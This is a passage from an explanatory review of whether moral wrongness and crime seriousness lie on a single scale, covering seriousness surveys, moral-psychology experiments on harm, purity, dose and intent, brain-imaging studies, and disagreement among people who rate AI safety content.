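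Agreement also depends on which crimes a survey includes. Almost everyone considers murder very serious and a parking offense trivial, so a list with many extreme crimes produces high correlations even if people disagree about everything in between. For property crimes alone, the correlation between black and white residents' averages was 0.67. Some of that drop is expected with any narrower range of seriousness, but other studies also find the most disagreement in the middle of the scale and about offenses without an obvious victim, such as drug use. A system that only needs to catch extreme cases can therefore rely on the consensus much more than one whose cut-off lies in the middle.

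Researchers also distinguish agreement about order from agreement about scores. Two people can rank crimes identically but, if one scores more harshly, disagree about which crimes fall above a fixed cut-off. A high correlation between their scores doesn't rule out this disagreement.

Jacoby and Cullen (1998), in *The Structure of Punishment Norms*, argue that researchers should measure how much people's views vary instead of asking whether society has a consensus. They also criticize the lists of crimes used in surveys, which usually give little more than the type of crime and the harm done, far less than courts know. One remedy is to describe each crime in a short story and vary many details at random, such as the offender's record and the victim's age. Researchers can then estimate how much each detail matters without asking anyone to rate every combination.

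The details of a crime can change its score a great deal. In the 1977 survey, a robbery in which a gunman wounded the victim and took $1,000 scored 21.0, while one in which someone used force to take $10 and hurt nobody scored 5.1. Trynes tested this effect by giving 51 people a more serious and a less serious version of each of ten crimes. The crimes' positions on the scale shifted systematically with the amount of harm. So people can apply a common order to particular events, but the name of an offense covers too wide a range of events to have a single position in that order.

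### Seriousness, wrongness and harm

Ratings of a crime's seriousness may not measure its wrongness. Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, mailed a questionnaire to 665 randomly selected people in Dallas and received 336 usable replies, mostly from white residents. It asked about the wrongfulness, harmfulness and seriousness of crimes. The answers on wrongfulness and harmfulness formed two distinct dimensions, and crimes against persons, property and public order differed systematically on them.

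People rated a crime's seriousness according to its wrongness or its harmfulness, whichever they considered greater. Suppose one crime scores 8 for wrongness and 3 for harmfulness, and another scores 3 for wrongness and 8 for harmfulness. If seriousness simply equaled the higher score, both crimes would score 8 for seriousness, although the first is far more wrong. The actual pattern was probably less exact, but a seriousness scale would still fail to distinguish these two types of crime.

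A substantial minority of the Dallas respondents saw no differences in moral gravity between crimes. They seem to have thought, like the Stoics, that all crimes are equally wrong, and they judged seriousness by harm alone. Their answers would look ordinary in a survey that asked only about seriousness, since they too would rank murder above shoplifting. People can therefore agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness even if some of them don't believe that wrongness comes in degrees.

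Warr's sample was small and local, and only half of those who received the questionnaire returned a usable reply. But a later study by Adriaenssen and colleagues also found that wrongness and harm both predict seriousness, with wrongness the better predictor. Its questionnaire included an instruction to consider both, which may have encouraged people to do so. A recent review, *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025), criticizes even studies of harm and wrongness for often failing to integrate the two with the offender's intent, and develops a new scale in response.

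### Six kinds of strictness

*Exploring the Dimensions of Judged Offense Seriousness* (Gottfredson, 1981) separated differences between acts from differences between raters more carefully than most later research has. In the study, 1,024 students at five American colleges and universities rated 162 offenses from 1 to 15. An impulsive killing of a stranger ranked first. The item "Two people willingly engage in a homosexual act" ranked last, with one of the widest spreads of answers on the list, and it shows that a scale of judged seriousness includes the prejudices of its time.

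An ordinary correlation subtracts each offense's own average before comparing the answers. The averages are what makes murder more serious than loitering, so this removes the very thing a scale of acts should measure. Gottfredson instead subtracted a single average for all offenses and raters, $\bar X$:

$$C_{jk}=\frac{\sum_i (X_{ij}-\bar X)(X_{ik}-\bar X)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (X_{ij}-\bar X)^2\,\sum_i (X_{ik}-\bar X)^2}},$$

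where $X_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s score for offense $j$. In the example with Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee, the overall average is 5. The ordinary correlation between littering and assault is zero, but this coefficient is −0.90, because every rater puts littering below 5 and assault above it.

With this coefficient, the largest component in the students' ratings matched the order of the offenses' averages almost perfectly and accounted for 31 percent of the variation. A second component, which mostly involved offenses of middling seriousness, accounted for another 21 percent. Gottfredson interprets both components as agreement about where offenses belong on the scale, so agreement would account for about half the variation. The other half is noise and differences between people.

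Gottfredson then studied those differences with ordinary correlations and found six groups of offenses, which together accounted for 44 percent of the remaining variation:

- vice and offenses without a clear victim, such as gambling and marijuana use
- assault and other bodily harm
- theft and damage to property
- offenses against the social order, many of them by people with power, such as a manufacturer who pollutes a water supply or an employer who discriminates by race
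- serious drug offenses
- fraud.

Gottfredson split the sample in half at random and found the same six groups in both halves, so the groups probably aren't due to chance.

Gottfredson compares seriousness to the "bigness" of sticks, which combines length, weight and width. People could agree fairly well about which sticks in a pile are big, but they would hesitate between a short, heavy stick and a long, light one. The comparison is apt, but the six groups of offenses don't establish it or show that people judge crimes on six different scales. The groups come from data without the offenses' averages, so they show which offenses the same people tend to be strict about. Students who took an unusually severe view of gambling also took one of prostitution, but they may still have used a single scale and disagreed with the others only about where vice falls on it.

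Some students also rated nearly everything as more serious than others did. Before Gottfredson rotated the results to separate the six groups, the largest component accounted for 27 percent of the variation and the next for only 6 percent. The largest component is a general factor, but it reflects differences in strictness among the students rather than differences among the acts they rated. Students would differ in this way if they had different thresholds for calling an act serious or simply used the numbers differently.

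But one threshold per person wasn't enough, because scores for strictness about vice and about bodily harm correlated at only 0.26. Gottfredson also compared students with several groups from the criminal justice system, and totaled each person's ratings for each of the six types of offense. The figures below are the group averages of those totals, divided by the number of offenses of each type. Higher numbers mean more serious.

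| Average rating per offense | Students | Police | Prison inmates | Judges and lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm | 1.26 | 1.13 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Property | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.38 | −0.24 |
| Social order | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| Vice | −0.43 | −0.56 | −0.78 | −1.30 |

All four groups ranked bodily harm as most serious and vice as least serious, but the order in between depended on the group. Police officers considered property crimes more serious than offenses against the social order, and inmates thought the reverse. The two samples had only 74 people each, but the gaps are large compared with their likely error. Adjusting for each group's overall strictness cannot reconcile the two orders. This is a modest example of stable groups ranking two types of wrong in opposite orders, which would count against a single scale.

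### A shared line in three German cities

A more recent study supports a common scale, at least for less serious crimes. *The perceived seriousness of crimes* (Borg, Hermann and Bilsky, 2022) used mail surveys from Pforzheim, Mannheim and Heidelberg. Between 1,648 and 2,446 people in each city rated every offense, from fare evasion to robbery, on a scale from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (very bad).

Borg and colleagues analyzed individual answers instead of averages. Their model places each person and each crime as a point on a map, and the distance between the two points represents that person's rating of the crime. The crimes have the same positions for everyone, and only the people's positions vary. The researchers didn't specify how the crimes should be arranged, but in all three cities the crimes fell almost on a straight line.

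People then differ in how far they are from the line on which the crimes lie. Suppose a minor crime is at one end of the line and a serious one is 3 units along it. Someone 1 unit to the side of the minor crime is 1 unit from it and about 3.2 from the serious one. Someone 4 units to the side is 4 units from the minor crime and 5 from the serious one. The second person is further from both crimes, so they rate both as worse, and they see less difference between them. Older people and those who valued tradition and security tended to be further from the line. Gender made almost no difference.

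In Pforzheim, the model's error was 0.105, compared with at least 0.156 when the researchers shuffled the ratings at random. Adding a third dimension reduced it only to 0.090, so a two-dimensional map is probably enough for these crimes. Even if the crimes lie along a line on the map, people share a common order only if most of them stand in the right region. The model treats a rating as the distance between a person and a crime, so a person near the serious end of the line would rate a serious crime as less bad than a minor one.

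The list of offenses made it easy for respondents to agree. Most offenses averaged above 6 out of 7, even though the researchers had left out murder, rape and arson because they expected nearly everyone to give them the top rating. Sixteen percent of respondents gave every offense the same rating, nearly always the highest. Such answers fit the model well but give no information about the order of crimes. Fare evasion and tax fraud fit worst, accounting for 19 and 14 percent of the total error, compared with the 7 percent expected if every offense had contributed equally. Another group of respondents fit the model except that they took all the property crimes less seriously. Borg and colleagues accept that a longer and more varied list of crimes might need more dimensions.

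Their results don't contradict Gottfredson's. A map can fit most people well even when a minority sees one type of crime differently, and the German list had no bribed legislators, polluting factories or racist employers to compare with the thefts. People seem to mostly agree on how serious ordinary crimes are relative to each other, but to agree less about crimes where their politics or experience of the law divides them.

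### Moral vignettes and questionnaires

Psychologists also ask about wrongs other than crimes, such as lies, betrayals and insults, often in short stories called vignettes. Knutson and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral norms for condensed moral vignettes*, collected ratings of vignettes that drew on real episodes in people's lives. They found three factors that describe the acts, which they called norm violation, intention and social affect, meaning the emotional side of the episode. A careless accident that causes great distress and a cold, deliberate breach of a rule would differ on all three, and combining them into a single score would require weighing one factor against another.

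Other studies seem similar but describe differences between raters. Clifford and colleagues (2015) wrote the Moral Foundations Vignettes, each of which describes an act that breaks one kind of moral rule, such as those against cruelty, cheating, disloyalty or degrading behavior. When people rated how wrong the acts were, their answers largely grouped by the kind of rule, so someone who is unusually strict about one betrayal tends to be strict about others. Betrayal and cruelty could still share a common order, just as littering and assault could in the example with Ann and Ben, where the correlations were zero. But the grouping suggests that one threshold per rater is too few for moral violations, as it was for crimes.

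General factors in moral questionnaires need the same care. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people which considerations matter to them when judging right and wrong. Conservatives tend to give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and purity, so a general factor in the answers can closely resemble the left-right political spectrum. Such a factor would show where respondents stand politically, and nobody could use it to rate how wrong a theft or a slur is.

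*Are Utilitarian/Deontological Preferences Unidimensional?* (Laakasuo and Sundvall, 2016) studies dilemmas in which someone can harm one person to save several others. A single factor in such answers measures how willing people are to accept the sacrifice. Two people at opposite ends of that factor could still rank these acts the same way, agreeing that pushing a stranger off a bridge is worse than diverting a train and that both are worse than breaking a promise.

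## Experiments and brain imaging on what makes an act seem more wrong

Surveys can show that people rate a stabbing as more serious than a bribe, but not why, because the two acts differ in many ways. In an experiment, researchers can change a single feature of an act, such as how many people it hurts or whether the person meant to do it, and measure how much the wrongness rating changes. If one variable determined all these ratings, a scale of wrongness would just be a scale of that variable, and the main candidate is harm.

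### Harm alone or several foundations

Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, defend the harm-based account. On this account, people's mental template of a wrong is someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim, and an act seems more wrong the more harm they perceive in it. What people perceive as harm depends on what they believe. The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that Brahmins in India condemned a son who ate chicken shortly after his father's death, while people in Chicago didn't. The Brahmins thought the meal would keep the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. So the two groups may have agreed that harm is what matters but disagreed about what causes it.

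Pluralists interpret the same interviews differently, because the Brahmins also spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues drew partly on this work to develop Moral Foundations Theory, which proposes that people have at least five innate moral mechanisms, which respond to harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. In Haidt's best-known demonstration, participants judged a story about a brother and sister who have safe, consensual sex. Many called this wrong because a child might have birth defects, and the experimenter pointed out that the couple had used contraception. Once the experimenter had dismissed all their reasons, participants stopped offering new ones but often still condemned the act. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterward.

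Neither account settles whether wrongness has a single scale. Several ingredients can add up to one number. And even if a broken leg and a soul shut out of the afterlife both count as harm, someone still has to decide how much of one equals the other. The experiments are most useful for checking whether the ingredients combine in the same way across acts and people.

### How much the amount matters

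If perceived harm explains all judgments of wrongness, doing more of a wrong act should make it worse in much the same way, whatever kind of wrong it is. Rottman and Young (2019), in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm*, tested this on 426 American adults. They paired harmful acts with "impure" ones, such as sexual taboos and sacrilege, and varied the amount or frequency (the "dose") using the same words for both kinds of act. For example, a person throws a small or a large rock at a farm animal, or eats a small or a large amount of flesh from a corpse. Participants rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100.

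| Study | People | Points added by the higher dose, harms | Points added by the higher dose, impure acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 81 | 12.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 (very small amounts) | 168 | 9.4 | 4.4 |

Participants judged the harms and the impure acts about equally wrong on average, so overall severity doesn't explain the gap. Rottman and Young think impurity works like contamination. For example, people dislike the idea of wearing a sweater that once belonged to an unsavory person, even after a thorough wash. If a trace is enough to taint something, adding more makes little difference. But participants judged impure acts somewhat worse at a higher dose in all three studies, and Rottman and Young accept that the two kinds of wrong may differ only in degree.

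The same change in wording doesn't necessarily add the same amount of harm, however. Punching 20 people instead of one creates 19 more victims, while inappropriately touching 20 corpses instead of one causes no one else physical pain. A defender of the harm-based account could say that the higher dose added less harm to the impure acts.

Critics, including Gray, also object that impure acts are much weirder than ordinary harms, which may explain why the dose matters so little. In a master's project, *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, Boots (2025) tested this by inventing weird harms. In one, a person takes hungry bears from a bicycle-riding circus act and releases them inside an elementary school. The 314 participants rated ten acts of each type, each at a randomly chosen dose.

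| Average wrongness | Low dose | High dose | Effect of dose (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 68.5 | 80.2 | 0.39 |
| Weird harms | 72.7 | 81.9 | 0.27 |
| Impure acts | 73.4 | 75.3 | 0.02 |

Here *d* is the estimated difference in ratings between the doses, divided by a measure of how much the ratings vary. Weirdness slightly reduced the effect of dose, but explains only a small part of the gap between harms and impure acts. A lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain the gap either, since the weird harms started almost as high as the impure acts and still rose by 9 points.

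In the pilot study for this experiment, a separate group rated the harmfulness of the acts from 1 to 7, which provides a rough check on whether the higher dose added less perceived harm to the impure acts. Ordinary harms scored 0.96 points above impure acts at the low dose and 1.37 above at the high dose, as a harm theorist would expect. But weird harms scored 1.23 points above impure acts at the low dose and 1.10 above at the high dose, so the higher dose added no more perceived harm to weird harms than to impure acts. It still made the weird harms seem much more wrong and the impure acts hardly any worse. These differences in harmfulness are small, but they are hard to explain if perceived harm is all that counts.

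Boots acknowledges that some of the weird harms could seem silly, like burning someone's arm with a Donald Duck magnifying glass, whereas cannibalism and incest are unsettling. But several other weird harms are unsettling too, and Boots found no sign that the silly ones explained the result. Some other quality of impure acts could still make people ignore the dose. Disagreement between raters may also contribute. At the higher dose, the standard deviation of ratings fell from 29.7 to 24.4 for harms but stayed at about 32 for impure acts. Perhaps some people consider an impure act very wrong in any amount and others don't consider it wrong at all, so neither group responds to the dose.

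People could still be placing all these acts on one scale of wrongness, but the same increase in amount doesn't raise every act equally on it. A model that learned the effect of quantity from assaults would overestimate the wrongness of repeated desecration. In Boots's averages, impure acts rank above ordinary harms at the low dose and below them at the high dose. Ten acts of each type are too few to be sure of either ranking, but the reversal illustrates why a category of wrongs may have no fixed place in the order.

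### Suffering and injustice

Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2019), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, measured suffering separately from injustice because people accept some suffering as justified, as in punishment or self-defense. Piazza and Sousa describe the four studies in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. In the first study, people recalled wrongs from their everyday lives and rated each on ten qualities, including how unfair, dishonest, selfish, painful or gross it was. In the later studies, Americans and Greeks rated ten wrongful acts that the researchers supplied.

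In both countries, injustice best predicted how wrong people considered an act, and impurity was also an important predictor. Suffering mattered for some acts but added little overall. Disrespect for authority contributed slightly, more so among Greeks, and disloyalty hardly mattered. These results are evidence against a theory based on suffering alone, but they don't fit Moral Foundations Theory well either, because some of its five foundations contributed almost nothing.

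Results of this kind show what each quality adds to the others, which can make a relevant quality look unimportant. Suppose that wrongness correlates at 0.8 with injustice and at 0.6 with suffering, and that injustice and suffering correlate at 0.7. The weights in a standard regression would be

$$\frac{0.8-0.7\times0.6}{1-0.7^2}\approx0.75\ \text{for injustice},\qquad \frac{0.6-0.7\times0.8}{1-0.7^2}\approx0.08\ \text{for suffering}.$$

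In this invented example, suffering predicts wrongness fairly well but gets almost no weight, because injustice already provides most of the same information. "Unjust" is also close in meaning to "wrong," so people who have already decided that an act is wrong will probably call it unjust too. Their injustice ratings then partly repeat the judgment that those ratings are supposed to explain.

Gray and colleagues use "harm" to mean more than pain, and they doubt that people see supposedly harmless wrongs as harmless. An experimenter can tell participants that an act of incest has no bad consequences, but they may not believe it. Gray and colleagues also reviewed psychologists' definitions of purity and found about nine, from respecting God to not eating gross things. They conclude that these have little in common except that none involves obvious harm to another person, and that purity is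 therefore neither a coherent construct nor a separate source of moral judgment.

Some of the pluralists' own data support Gray and colleagues on perceived harm. In Rottman and Young's second study, the impure acts averaged 55 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 68 for the harms, so participants evidently didn't consider them harmless. But this doesn't show that perceived harm made the acts seem wrong, since people may also call an act harmful because they disapprove of it.

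### Intentions

Intent makes a large difference to how wrong an act seems. In 2011, Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported that it matters less for impure acts. Their participants judged poisoning a coworker's coffee much less wrong when it was an accident, but washing one's own mouth with urine only slightly less wrong. The comparison is loose because washing one's mouth with urine is also weirder and less serious than poisoning a coworker, and it affects nobody else.

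Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020), in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, used everyday acts that were more alike and found no significant difference between harms and impure acts. But they used only 14 scenarios. In 2026, Sweetman and McManus, in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, calculated that this design had at most a 25 percent chance of detecting a small effect, however many people took part. They repeated the experiment with 226 people and 70 scenarios. In one scenario, a passenger leaving a subway car either pulls the emergency brake or farts, on purpose or by accident.

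On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated deliberate acts 2.1 points more wrong than accidental ones on average. The gap was about 2.4 points for harms and 1.9 for impure acts. Intent therefore mattered more for harms, as Young and Saxe reported, but the difference was a modest half a point, or 0.27 standard deviations. Adjusting for weirdness hardly changed this difference.

These figures are based on the assumption that the points on an ordinal scale are equally spaced, and many ratings were bunched at the ends of the scale. When Sweetman and McManus used a model that assumes only an order, the difference grew to 0.39 standard deviations on the model's underlying scale. The difference in the 2020 data also became statistically significant under this model, so the earlier finding of no difference depended partly on the assumption of equal spacing.

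Sweetman and McManus conclude that their results don't fit strictly separate systems for judging harm and impurity, since intention matters greatly in both. The results are equally consistent with loosely separate systems and with a single system that gives intention less weight for impure acts.

Participants in the experiment also rated the impure acts just as harmful as the harms, which fits Gray's view. But they rated deliberate acts a full point more harmful than accidental versions of the same acts. Pulling the emergency brake delays the train equally whether or not the passenger meant to do it, so harm ratings probably reflect moral judgment as well as consequences. In the terms used for latent constructs, they behave partly like effects of a judgment of wrongness. If so, a close match between harm and wrongness ratings can't show that harm causes that judgment.

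People also differ in how much intentions matter to them, as Kupfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Mental states*, a review of this research. Suppose two raters judge an accident that does 4 points of harm and a deliberate insult that does 2. The first rater adds 3 points for a deliberate act and the second adds 1. Both give the accident a 4, but the first gives the insult a 5 and the second gives it a 3, so they disagree about which act is worse. Correcting for how strict each rater is overall wouldn't remove that disagreement.

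### Looking for wrongness in the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of moral violations and of breaches of social convention. Judging moral violations consistently involved brain areas used to think about other people's minds, more than judging breaches of convention did. An algorithm could also identify from the brain activity which kind of moral violation a person was judging. Hopp told UC Santa Barbara's news service that moral monism and pluralism are therefore "not necessarily mutually exclusive." Sweetman and McManus point out that the descriptions also differed in severity and weirdness, so the activity that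 seemed specific to one kind of violation may partly reflect those differences.

*A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, a later preprint by Hopp, Youk and colleagues, looked for brain activity that tracks how wrong an act seems. The researchers trained a model on scans of 64 people in Santa Barbara to predict each person's ratings of wrongness, from 1 to 4. They then tested it on 87 other people. The correlations between predicted and actual ratings were 0.60 in Santa Barbara, 0.49 at Duke University and 0.42 in Amsterdam. When the model compared a person's brain activity for acts rated 1 and acts rated 4, it identified the higher rating for all 30 people in Amsterdam. Neighboring ratings were harder to distinguish, and in the Santa Barbara test group the model did no better than chance at telling a 1 from a 2.

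Models trained on one type of violation could often predict ratings of another. A model trained only on physical harm predicted ratings of unfair acts with a correlation of 0.50 and ratings of impure acts with 0.57. This is good evidence that judgments of different wrongs share a signal. A model trained on every type did better, with correlations of 0.77 or more for each, but it also had much more training data.

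The evidence is weaker for differences within one type of wrong. Hopp, Youk and colleagues also averaged the signal for each description across people and compared it with the average rating. Across all descriptions, the correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 in the four groups. But within a single type, the correlation was statistically significant in all four groups only for impure acts. For unfair acts, it was at least 0.80 in two groups and 0.28 and 0.04 in the others. Each type had few descriptions, so these figures are imprecise. Still, a signal could correlate strongly with the ratings overall because it distinguishes types of violation that differ in average wrongness, even if it ranks acts within a type poorly.

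### A shared signal without a shared scale

Even a brain signal that perfectly matched wrongness ratings could reflect many different ways of judging acts. Anyone who answers on a scale from 1 to 4 has to turn whatever they considered into one number, and some activity in the brain must correspond to that number. Suppose one rater scores acts by $2h+p$ and another by $h+2p$, where $h$ is injury and $p$ is impurity. The first rater gives a 2 to an act with $h=1$ and $p=0$ and a 1 to an act with $h=0$ and $p=1$, while the second gives the reverse scores. If each person's brain activity tracked their own ratings, a model could predict both people's ratings perfectly, although they rank the acts in opposite orders. Researchers who find a shared direction for wrongness inside a language model face a similar problem.

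A shared brain signal also wouldn't show that different wrongs are commensurable, meaning that a common measure applies to them. A judge at a county fair can score cakes and ponies from 1 to 10, and a scanner might well detect a signal that tracks the scores. That wouldn't make a cake that scores 7 as good as a pony that scores 7, since the judge may have meant "good for a cake" and "good for a pony." Likewise, someone who thinks that reading a neighbor's medical file and overcharging a customer can't be compared still has to pick a number for each, and may give both a 3.

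The signal may also partly depend on being asked to grade wrongness, because Hopp, Youk and colleagues collected the data from all four groups while participants rated how wrong the descriptions were. It might be weaker or absent when people simply see someone do something wrong. It probably doesn't just reflect choosing a high number, because it hardly predicted how people rated their negative feelings about unpleasant pictures (a correlation of 0.04).

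Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by scanning people who watched a full-length war film and didn't have to judge anything. Another 43 people watched the film in short clips and rated the clips for 20 qualities, such as harm, cheating, loyalty and respect for authority. The researchers grouped qualities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together into four dimensions, which they called virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. They then looked for brain activity that accompanied each dimension.

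Harm, cheating, betrayal, oppression and degradation all fell under a single dimension, vice, although Moral Foundations Theory assigns them to different foundations. This is some evidence for a common dimension of wrongness, but subversion of authority fell under a separate dimension, rebellion. Vice was associated with activity in many brain regions, and all four dimensions had some effect on activity in the temporoparietal junction, which helps people work out what others are thinking. But regions that responded to many moral qualities also tended to respond to many social ones, so some of the shared activity may come from following the characters rather than judging them. The grouping may also depend heavily on the choice of film. In a war film, scenes of killing often involve oppression and degradation too, so ratings of these qualities would rise and fall together even if viewers judged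 each by its own standard.

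## Disagreement among people who rate content for safety

Developers usually train a safety classifier on labels that combine several people's ratings, for example by averaging them or taking a majority vote. The combined label does not show how much the raters disagreed or why. Whether that matters depends on the kind of disagreement.

### Noise, thresholds and orders

Suppose three people rate how serious three texts are, from 0 to 10.

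| | Joke about a religion | Insult to a politician | Shoplifting tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Raters A and B rank the texts in the same order, but B scores each one a point higher. They differ only in their rater thresholds, so subtracting a point from B's scores removes the disagreement. C ranks the texts in the reverse order, so adding or subtracting a constant couldn't make C agree with A. Unlike both of these differences, noise wouldn't recur if the same people rated the same texts again. A misclick is noise, and so is a 4 from someone who would have given a 3 on another day.

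Averaging reduces noise, and it does little harm when raters differ only in their thresholds. Averaging A's and B's scores gives 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5, which preserves the order they share. But averaging A's and C's scores gives 3.5, 3 and 3.5, which ranks the insult as the least serious text and ties the other two, although both raters put the insult in the middle.

The same average can also come from very different ratings. A text that ten people all rate 4 has a mean of 4, and so does a text that five people rate 1 and five rate 7. A site with a cut-off of 5 would publish both, although half the raters scored the second text well above that. Reporting the standard deviation (0 for the first text and 3 for the second) would distinguish them, but it wouldn't show whether the people who gave a 7 are strict about everything or object to that text in particular.

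### Telling them apart

The simplest way to measure noise is to have each person rate the same text twice. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on toxic comments, notes that one person may label a borderline comment differently on different occasions, but it found no work that focused on this inconsistency.

Researchers can also test whether disagreement is stable by splitting each person's ratings into two halves and checking whether both depart from the consensus in the same way. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) did this for people who judged emotional situations. Departures in the two halves correlated at 0.66, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled which person gave which rating. So those raters' disagreements were largely stable, though safety ratings could be noisier.

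Raters who differ consistently may differ in where they set the threshold or in how they order the content. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) uses Daniel Kahneman and colleagues' terms for a similar distinction, calling differences in overall strictness "level noise" and differences in what judges value most "pattern noise." *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) applies these terms to doctors who graded AI answers to health questions. Differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in their pass-or-fail labels, so correcting each doctor's threshold would remove little of the disagreement. The doctor and the grading criterion together left 81.8 percent of the variance unexplained. This remainder includes both pattern noise and random error, which the analysis doesn't separate.

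Some statistical models count a different order as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the error in a label into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt}=\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt},$$

where $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of item $j$, $\rho_i$ is the stable tendency of rater $i$, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is situational noise in session $t$. The one-point gap between A and B fits into $\rho_i$. C's reversed order doesn't, because $\rho_i$ is the same for every text, so it ends up in $\sigma_{ijt}$ with the misclicks.

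Common measures of agreement can be misleading too. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If B's scores were 5, 6 and 8, each three points above A's, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, but alpha would be 0.01. Something similar happened in *Too Late to Prune* (2026), where four people scored teams' proposals. Each rater's average score fell between 3.05 and 5.36, and alpha was close to zero, but the mean of the four raters' scores had a reliability of 0.44.

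### Early studies of chatbots and images

Safety ratings differ between groups of people. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed the ratings that 252 people in the United States and India gave to 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of the 23 Black raters who judged it, 70 percent called it unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 white raters.

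A single conversation can't show whether the Black raters had lower thresholds in general or saw a danger in this reply that others missed. For 656 of the conversations, Homan and colleagues had expert ratings of severity on four levels, from benign to extreme. Their model predicted ratings slightly better when it allowed raters to differ in how strongly they responded to severity. Raters who differ in this way can still rank conversations in the same order. But the gap between their scores changes with severity, so subtracting a constant from one rater's scores wouldn't remove it.

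Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, asked 630 people to rate how harmful they found about 1,000 AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.08 among women and 0.85 among men, and 1.20 among Black raters and 0.77 among white raters. The groups could differ in how harmful an image must be to get a given score, in how they rank the images by harm, or in both.

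*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same project, examined which images each group flagged. Women flagged more images than men did, and most of the images that men flagged were also flagged by women, as we would expect if both groups rank the images in the same order but women have a lower threshold for flagging them. Differences between ethnic groups depended more on topic. Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images involving bias that the remaining raters collectively considered safe. South Asian raters also flagged several violent and sexual images that others didn't, while Latinx raters differed from the others mainly on bias. As with the hate-speech raters, one threshold per group may not be enough to explain these differences.

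Agreement between individuals was low, at 0.24. However, Rastogi and colleagues deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters, so people would probably agree more about ordinary images.

### One true severity and many perceptions

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, used these image ratings to measure how closely each group's scores follow severity. In their model, each item $i$ has one true severity $V_i$, which nobody can observe. Rater $j$ perceives it through a personal perception function $f_j$:

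$$V_i^j=f_j(V_i).$$

When a rater scores items, an item that seems more severe never has a lower chance of a high score, as in item response theory. The function linking apparent severity to that chance can have a different shape for each rater, so raters don't need to share a scale of distances, unlike in a Rasch model.

Mishra and colleagues call raters responsive to severity if an item is more likely to be severe with each step up the scale, and if severe items generally get higher scores than mild ones. They test this without observing $V$ by using a yes-or-no reference, which comes either from trained raters who follow guidelines or from the other members of the crowd.

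They measure the first property with monotonic precision area. For each score $s$, $\text{Precision}(s)$ is the share of items with that score that the reference calls unsafe. The measure compares this share with the highest share found among lower scores:

$$Y(s)=\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\Big[\text{Precision}(s)-\max_{0\le j\le i}\text{Precision}(j)\Big].$$

Adding up $Y(s)$ for all scores and dividing by the largest possible total gives a number from 0 to 1. Suppose 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the items a group scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively, are unsafe according to the reference. The result is 0.60. If the shares were 10, 40, 40, 40 and 80 percent, the result would fall to 0.47, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 would no longer mark different levels of severity.

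The second measure, weighted recall area, is

$$\sum_s P(\text{score}<s\mid\text{safe})\,P(\text{score}=s\mid\text{unsafe}).$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as failures. The table shows the harmonic mean of the two measures for each ethnic group, with trained raters as the reference.

| Combined responsiveness | Sexual images | Violent images | Images involving bias |
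|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| South Asian | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| East Asian | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Latinx | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The type of image made more difference than the raters' group. Every group was least responsive on bias, perhaps because bias is harder to judge. The first measure also tends to be low when few of the reference ratings are "unsafe", so comparisons between types of image are rough.

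When the researchers divided raters more finely by ethnicity, age and gender, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area, but their weighted recall area was similar to other groups'. So they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did, but a higher score from them was weaker evidence of greater severity under the guidelines. When the researchers compared raters with the crowd instead of the guidelines, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines cover harms that historically marginalized people notice and the crowd overlooks.

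The researchers also analyzed 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, again using the crowd's ratings as the reference. Groups for whom religion was important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower monotonic precision area. Raters aged 18 to 24 had the highest combined scores.

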